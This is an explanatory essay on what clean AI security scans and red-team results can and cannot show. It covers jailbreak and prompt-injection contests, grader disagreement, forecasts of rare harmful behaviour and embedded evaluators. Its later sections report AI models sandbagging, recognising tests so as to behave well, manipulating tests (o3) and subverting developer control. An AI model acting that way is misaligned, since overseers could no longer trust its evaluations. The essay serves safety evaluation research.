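*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a nearly clean AI report on curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. curl had already been through years of fuzzing and several audits, and its maintainers had fixed between 200 and 300 bugs after scans with other AI tools. The report, which they received on 6 May, came from a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and no memory-safety flaws. The maintainers accepted one of the five, which was of low severity.

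Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools and thought the excitement about it was mainly marketing. He also expected more flaws to turn up, and they did. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a single release in June fixed 18 flaws. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) records nine fixes in the next release and 22 in the October release.

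Some of these flaws were certainly in the code that the May scan covered. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* lists the 25-year-old flaw as present from version 7.7 through 8.20.0, the current release in May. Two others were memory-safety flaws, a type the scan had not found. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* dates one to version 7.88.0, and curl's *CVE-2026-18924* dates the other to 7.44.0. All three were low severity, and the two memory-safety flaws affected only programs that used uncommon features.

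The three releases fixed 49 flaws in total, presumably including the one from the May report. If only half of them were present in May, the scan found about 4% of those.

The October release also fixed a high-severity flaw, the worst in curl for some time. The flaw may be newer than the May scan. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn that an Anthropic researcher found it with the company's new scanning service. In November, the same service reported 45 more vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why they confirmed so few.

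Better models are only one possible reason for the later discoveries. AISLE used a different system to find six of the 18 flaws fixed in June, and all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before November involved AI to some extent. Far more people were searching, with many different tools and instructions. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend on how well people direct these models and check their output. The May report came from one scan that someone outside the project ran, so another person with the same model might have found more.

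### How fast a clean report ages

If the target does not change, a clean report does not become weaker evidence about whether a flaw exists, but a claim about what other searchers are likely to find can become outdated much sooner because their tools improve.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

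These figures don't directly measure the cost of finding flaws, but they can illustrate the effect. In the earlier example, a clean $30,000 search supported a lower limit of $10,000 on the average cost of finding a serious flaw. If the cost of the same search halves every D months, then after t months:

lower limit ≈ $10,000 / 2^(t/D)

After a year, the limit is about $3,500 if costs halve every eight months, and about $1,700 if they halve every 4.7 months. A sudden improvement, or a tool that recognises a new kind of flaw, could lower it much faster.

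Similar tools may also lead several people to the same flaw. The official history of one flaw in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, lists reports from three finders on 4 March, 17 April and 7 May 2026, according to a comment on Calif's blog. This is a reason not to rely on the low rediscovery rates that Ablon and Bogart found in older data, although a single case cannot establish a new rate.

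An owner can check whether a clean report is out of date by keeping a private copy of the target with planted flaws and running each new agent on it several times. If the new agent finds many planted flaws that the old one missed, the owner has good reason to repeat the search on the real target. The planted flaws must stay unpublished because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a model may identify a known flaw only because its training data included it.

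## Why red teams get different results from the same AI model

In AI red-teaming, people or programs try to make an AI model behave in ways its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a crime or revealing private records. Suppose the online shop adds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The owner first needs a policy on unwanted behaviour, such as a rule that the assistant must never tell one customer about another's orders. Testers turn the policy into specific goals, such as obtaining a certain customer's address, and send the assistant messages that might achieve them. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides which replies broke the policy. The testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts the grader counts as successes, although many researchers use the share of goals achieved instead.

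A red team's results can change with the policy, the testers, the number of tries or the grader, even when the model stays the same, and exercises vary in all four. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red-teaming. Some exercises gave crowd workers 30 to 50 minutes per task, while testing in two of the six cases reportedly lasted six or seven months. People with little time sometimes kept returning to topics where harmful replies were easy to get, which may have left harder topics untested.

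### Policies and goals

A success rate means little if the test requests do not match the policy being tested, because a model that rightly answers harmless questions will look unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier study, all meant to break AI companies' usage rules. The requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one for an explanation of how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category.

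Even a carefully written policy leaves room for disagreement. In the survey by Feffer and colleagues, 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Two teams can therefore test the same model for "hateful content" but look for different things.

### Prolific and skilled attackers

In large exercises, a small share of the people make most of the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had 324 crowd workers make 38,961 attacks on its models. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were particularly good at getting harmful replies. These differences hardly affected the comparison between models, probably because Anthropic had assigned workers to models at random.

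Public competitions draw more people and offer prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, an average of about 31 each.

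That average probably describes few of them, judging by Gray Swan's next large contest, which tested indirect prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes by 464 people against 13 models. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the successes, an average of about 150 each, while the other 414 averaged two or three.

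The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the attempts. If they were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried far more. Skill or luck still mattered for rare discoveries. One participant contributed all 63 versions of an attack that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, some of those models might have looked safer.

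The ranking of the models seems more dependable than the rates, because it stayed largely stable throughout the contest and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has since held further rounds with newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

Programs can also act as attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the most capable attacking models match experienced human testers. It adds that people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods find.

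### One try or many

A model's replies usually vary by chance, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for several testers. The hypothetical cases below show the share of requests that succeed at least once.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance per try | Every request has a 20% chance per try | One request in five always succeeds, the rest never do |
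|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 20% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99% | 20% |
| 392 | 98% | Over 99% | 20% |

If one model has a 20% chance of failing each time a request is tried, and another always fails on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, a red team that tries each request once can't tell them apart. If it tries each request 50 times and counts an attack as successful when any try works, the two models' attack success rates are almost 80 points apart.

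Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, under 49 settings that control how much its replies vary. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more varied. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost none before, and 49 tries were often enough for one of those requests to succeed at least once.

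The researchers also sent Llama 2 the 160 requests from the earlier study, undisguised, 50 times each, with the model set to give very random replies. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for one undisguised try, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. The graders were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but much of that method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries. In another published comparison, one method scored 89% with 392 replies to choose from per request, while its rival scored 31% with only one.

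The number of tries may reverse a ranking of attack methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one method led another by 32 percentage points on a small open model. After they changed how many replies each method could use and how one of them organised its search, the method that had led trailed by 50 points. They made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

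The choice of what to count matters just as much. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, while Zou and colleagues report a rate of 12.7% based on user sessions. Participants produced every unwanted behaviour on every model at least once, so the rate by that count is 100%.

In the later contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate per attempt, at 8.5%, but in the rerun more attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) than against Gemini (45%). Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on.

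### Graders who disagree

Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated graders to eight attack methods on three small models. The first grader counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on people's judgements of which replies were more helpful and harmless. The third was an AI model that scored replies against written criteria. The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests on each model) that each grader counted as successes.

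| Attack method | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | AI model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Two of the graders ranked the less common languages first, and the other ranked them last. On one of the models, 31 of 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful. The classifier scored one method much higher than the AI grader did and others much lower, so it was not consistently more lenient or stricter.

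These procedures sometimes differed in how they chose among several replies, which may explain part of the gap. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the same 12 million replies to two graders. One counted 4.4% as successes and the other 0.3%.

Graders can reach similar totals while flagging different replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people judged 136 of 300 replies unsafe and an AI grader judged 150 unsafe. Two AI graders also differed by only about two percentage points in the share of 3,150 replies they called unsafe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared verdicts reply by reply and found only a moderate correlation between its AI graders.

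Human graders are not a firm standard either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks from zero to four. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is zero when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and one when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attackers, and 0.55 when the researchers left out the attackers and reduced the ratings to success or failure.

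Grading errors inflate results more when testers try each request many times. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. A model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on about 1% of requests with one try each, and on about 63% with 100 tries each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attack methods which generate many candidate replies can accumulate false positives this way.

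Another of Nguyen and colleagues' results is therefore hard to interpret. When Llama 2 gave one reply to each of 50 undisguised requests, it scored 0% with all three graders. When it gave 100 replies to each, it scored 100% when graded by refusal phrases and 50% with the AI grader. Some of those replies were incoherent or off the subject, so the rise may be partly real and partly error.

Prizes give people a reason to exploit a weak grader. One participant in the 2025 contest had to make an agent write French against its instructions and got the automated grader to accept a hundred repetitions of "week-end". The organisers let participants appeal to a stronger AI model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals could correct the first grader's wrongful rejections, but nobody had a reason to appeal against a false success.

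### Language, expertise and background

The clearest evidence about testers' backgrounds concerns language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared an automated system that used machine translation with human translators who attacked models through conversation. The translators got harmful replies 75.8% of the time and the automated system 59.8%. The gap was about 20 percentage points in Afrikaans but not significant in Kiswahili, which had only one translator. Success rates also differed between translators working in the same language. The automated system's lower scores coincided with poorer translations, so a model may look safe in a language only because the attacks were badly translated.

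Evidence on expertise is less direct. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, no crowd workers tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic staff informally found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the data. The researchers also could not tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry or engineering to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Feffer and colleagues found that experts explored different risks than crowd workers did, and in more detail, but the experts usually also had more time.

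Researchers have done little to test whether testers' demographic backgrounds change what they find. Ganguli and colleagues collected their attack data anonymously, so they could not link attacks to workers' answers in a demographic survey. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited people whom stereotypes target and describes their experience of the work, but it does not compare their findings with other testers'. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that most ready-made sets of test requests are in English, and argues that harms to groups absent from those sets may go unexamined.

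### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial, and give two conditions for comparing such rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the rates estimate comparable quantities. Comparing one try with the best of 392 fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately.

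Using the same grader for both models does not guarantee accuracy, because its errors may depend on how each model writes. For one try per request:

expected reported rate = (share of real successes the grader catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. For one model, the grader could detect 76% of successful attacks and wrongly count 16% of failed ones as successes. For the other, it could detect 90% and wrongly count 30%. The reported success rates would then be 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. Researchers can correct for this if they check the grader separately on each model and each attack method.

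The same conditions apply when two outside groups assess one model. No developer seems to have published a comparison of several groups testing the same version of a model with equal access and time. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed mostly involved different models, and only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. How much reputable assessors would disagree is therefore as uncertain as it is for penetration testing firms.

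If one group reports a 5% success rate for the shop's assistant and another reports 20%, the owner should first check that both tested the same version with the same settings and policy. If both groups saved every reply, a single grader can rescore them all, and the owner can count the same number of tries for each goal. Neither correction is possible if the groups saved only their final percentages. If a gap remains after these corrections, the most likely explanations are the goals the groups chose and the skill of their attackers. Having each group pursue the other's goals would help separate these explanations.

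## What a failure to elicit harmful behaviour shows

Suppose a red team tests the online shop's AI assistant and reports that it never disclosed another customer's order. The owner may want to know whether the assistant discloses orders in ordinary use, whether a determined person can make it disclose one, or whether it is able to disclose them at all. These questions need different evidence. If the assistant has no access to the order database, no request will extract an order from it. If it has access, the owner depends on its training and any filters around it, and a thousand ordinary conversations without a disclosure are little evidence of how well those protections would withstand an attacker.

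### Ordinary use

Suppose the owner checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no disclosure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 disclosures in ten million conversations. To bring the limit down to one in ten million, the owner would have to check 30 million conversations without finding a disclosure. These limits hold only if the grader catches every disclosure. If it misses half of them, the limit from 3,000 conversations doubles to 0.2%.

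A count of zero doesn't measure how close each request came to producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this closeness to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show. A model's replies to the same request vary, so each request has an *elicitation probability*, the share of replies that show the behaviour. Many requests that a model nearly always refuses have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

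The forecast concerns the riskiest request among n. If p is its elicitation probability, the researchers found that for large n:

−ln(p) ≈ c / n^k

The constants c and k come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the rest come from the formula.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour on a single try |
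|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

With one reply per request, the test would probably have found no harmful behaviour. But according to the forecast, among a million requests, one is likely to elicit it about once in 18 tries.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

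Measured on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, with the largest errors for tiny probabilities. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts there were right about whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

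The method assumes that later requests come from the same population as the test requests, and that the test is large enough to reveal how the riskiest requests behave. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption. The researchers also checked forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many requests as the test contained, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day.

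Small risks also add up. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is almost certain.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A given version of a program either contains a particular flaw or does not, so testers can list flaws, compare their lists and check each repair. A model's weaknesses cannot be listed this way, because two testers may get the same harmful reply with differently worded prompts, and there is no rule for deciding whether they have found one weakness or two. There is therefore no definite unit to count when making estimates from the overlap between testers' findings.

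A single failed attempt also means less than it usually would with a program, because a model's replies vary by chance.

Repairs to a model are also harder to confine than repairs to code. An engineer who corrects one line of code can usually work out which functions it affects, but further training can change a model's reply to any request. A clean result therefore applies only to the version tested, with the settings and filters used in the test. Success rates do not depend on a list of flaws, so they still make sense for models.

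### Determined attackers

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, so someone without expertise could use it to get help with every step of a long process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to prevent this with filters that check both what users type and what the model writes.

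Anthropic first tested a prototype privately, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It then opened a later version to the public for about a week in February 2025 and announced the results.

| Test | People | Estimated hours | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 405 invited | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nobody got adequate answers to all ten |
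| Public | 339 took part | 3,700 | Eight questions about chemical weapons | Four people passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the private test, an adequate answer needed at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, no participant got more than six qualifying answers.

The two outcomes conflict less than they appear to. If people find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours has a 28% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, the private test could not rule out a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours. Both calculations assume that every hour has the same, independent chance of producing a jailbreak, but the tests had different participants, questions and versions of the system. The private prototype also refused far more requests than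 later versions, which made it safer but less useful.

One private report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged a reply. They excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but an attacker would still have benefited from the mistake.

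Anthropic has since changed the system again. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of it. Neither 2025 result shows how hard the new system is to break.

Other defences did much worse when the attackers changed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recently proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks, which they adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

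For two of the defences against prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones. An online contest with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure they did not exploit grading errors.

The fixed sets often consisted of requests that had worked on earlier models, and a developer can block those without stopping new ones. Suppose nine in ten breakable defences pass such a test, and every sound defence does. A pass then lowers an 80% chance that the defence is breakable to only 78%. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail, but not what resources an ordinary attacker would need to defeat them.

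Expert time is a better measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

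Strong protection in one area does not imply strong protection elsewhere. Davies, who works at the institute, reports that eliciting biological misuse content took five hours, while eliciting other harmful content took ten minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Seven hours would deter a casual user, but it is one working day for an expert, who can then pass the jailbreak on to people with no expertise. The contrast between these seven hours and the thousands in Anthropic's private test also suggests that an hour of testing by one group is not equivalent to an hour by another. The institute's experts may have had more skill or better access, and they may have tested weaker systems.

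### Ability and under-elicitation

If a model cannot do something harmful, its safeguards against doing it hardly matter. But testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has, a problem researchers call *under-elicitation*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. It expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

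On the university network, GPT-5's results depended heavily on the software around it, and some agents refused a task that ARTEMIS carried out with the same models. A test that recorded only failures would not have distinguished between unwillingness, poor tools and real inability.

Further training can reveal more. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the request contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole ability without the password. The researchers had hidden the ability themselves, as a seeded flaw, so they could measure how well each method revealed it. An ability that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover, and people cannot write demonstrations of tasks that no person can do.

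Jones and colleagues warn that searching hard for a behaviour may turn up a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one by trying the wrong kind of input.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that somebody is testing it. Apollo Research studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers' intentions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

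Suppose a model would misbehave at rate p in real use, but recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. The chance that one test reveals the behaviour is then (1 − r) × p, and the upper limit after n clean tests becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − r)]

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the rate of harmful behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 cases in ten million uses. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results sets a limit.

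Testers rarely know r. They can look for remarks about being tested in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. More realistic tests and checks on records of actual use should help. A model that recognises a test of ability could deliberately fail it, which is called sandbagging. Some scores might instead overstate what a model can do, since METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

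### The argument from inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for a safety case based on inability, with cyberattacks as the example. In outline, such an argument has five steps:

1. The model could contribute to the harm only by certain routes.
2. Each route requires the model to perform certain tasks.
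3. Testers gave the model tasks no harder than these, with prompts and tools at least as good as an attacker would have.
4. The model failed.
5. The model therefore cannot make the harm much more likely.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't rely on any safeguard, so a jailbreak cannot undermine it. It also requires only that the model be unable to do one task on each route.

One objection is that nobody can list every route. A developer can test a step that every known route shares, but an attacker may find a route without that step. Under-elicitation is a problem for the third step. Testers can train the model on the tasks and require it to fail by a wide margin, so that modest improvements in prompting would not change the conclusion, but that margin shrinks as tools improve. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), attackers can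 keep improving their methods for years and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Training on demonstrations should expose some of it, but the evidence for this comes mainly from models that researchers had taught to hide an ability. A developer would have to show that the method also works on abilities the model might hide without being taught to.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability eventually stops holding as models improve. After Mythos Preview found decades-old flaws in heavily tested code, its developer could no longer argue that the model was unable to help with serious cyberattacks. A safety case for such a model has to rely on safeguards, monitoring and restricted access instead.

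Two outside reviews show that claims about a model's abilities can be contested. METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

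### What embedded assessors add

Until 2026, outside groups mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The tests had almost no chance of detecting a problem of that kind.

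Embedded assessors work inside the developer's offices and systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified.

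The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with four groups. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives the terms of its own arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
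| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that existing tests missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers |

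Apollo's plan shows how access could make a null result more informative. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is a null result, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. Evidence for the other three would help interpret that result. Evidence that training did not reward subversion would lower the prior probability of subversion. Records showing that no model attempted it during internal use would cover situations that the model might not recognise as tests. Evidence that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion would show how much weight to give a lack of alerts.

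Critics doubt that OpenAI's terms allow enough access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that assessors learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

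Secrecy also limits what readers can conclude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions, but the terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

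Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. This list serves the same purpose as the "not tried" mark in a penetration test report. Readers should also treat silence about internal models as missing evidence, since Transluce may not publish even a serious problem with them.

The OpenAI pilots had barely begun by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say how much more their assessors find than outside testers do. An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that access can matter a great deal. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not. One unsuccessful team is too few to measure the effect of access, but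 developers could give embedded assessors similar models with planted behaviours and publish how many the assessors find.
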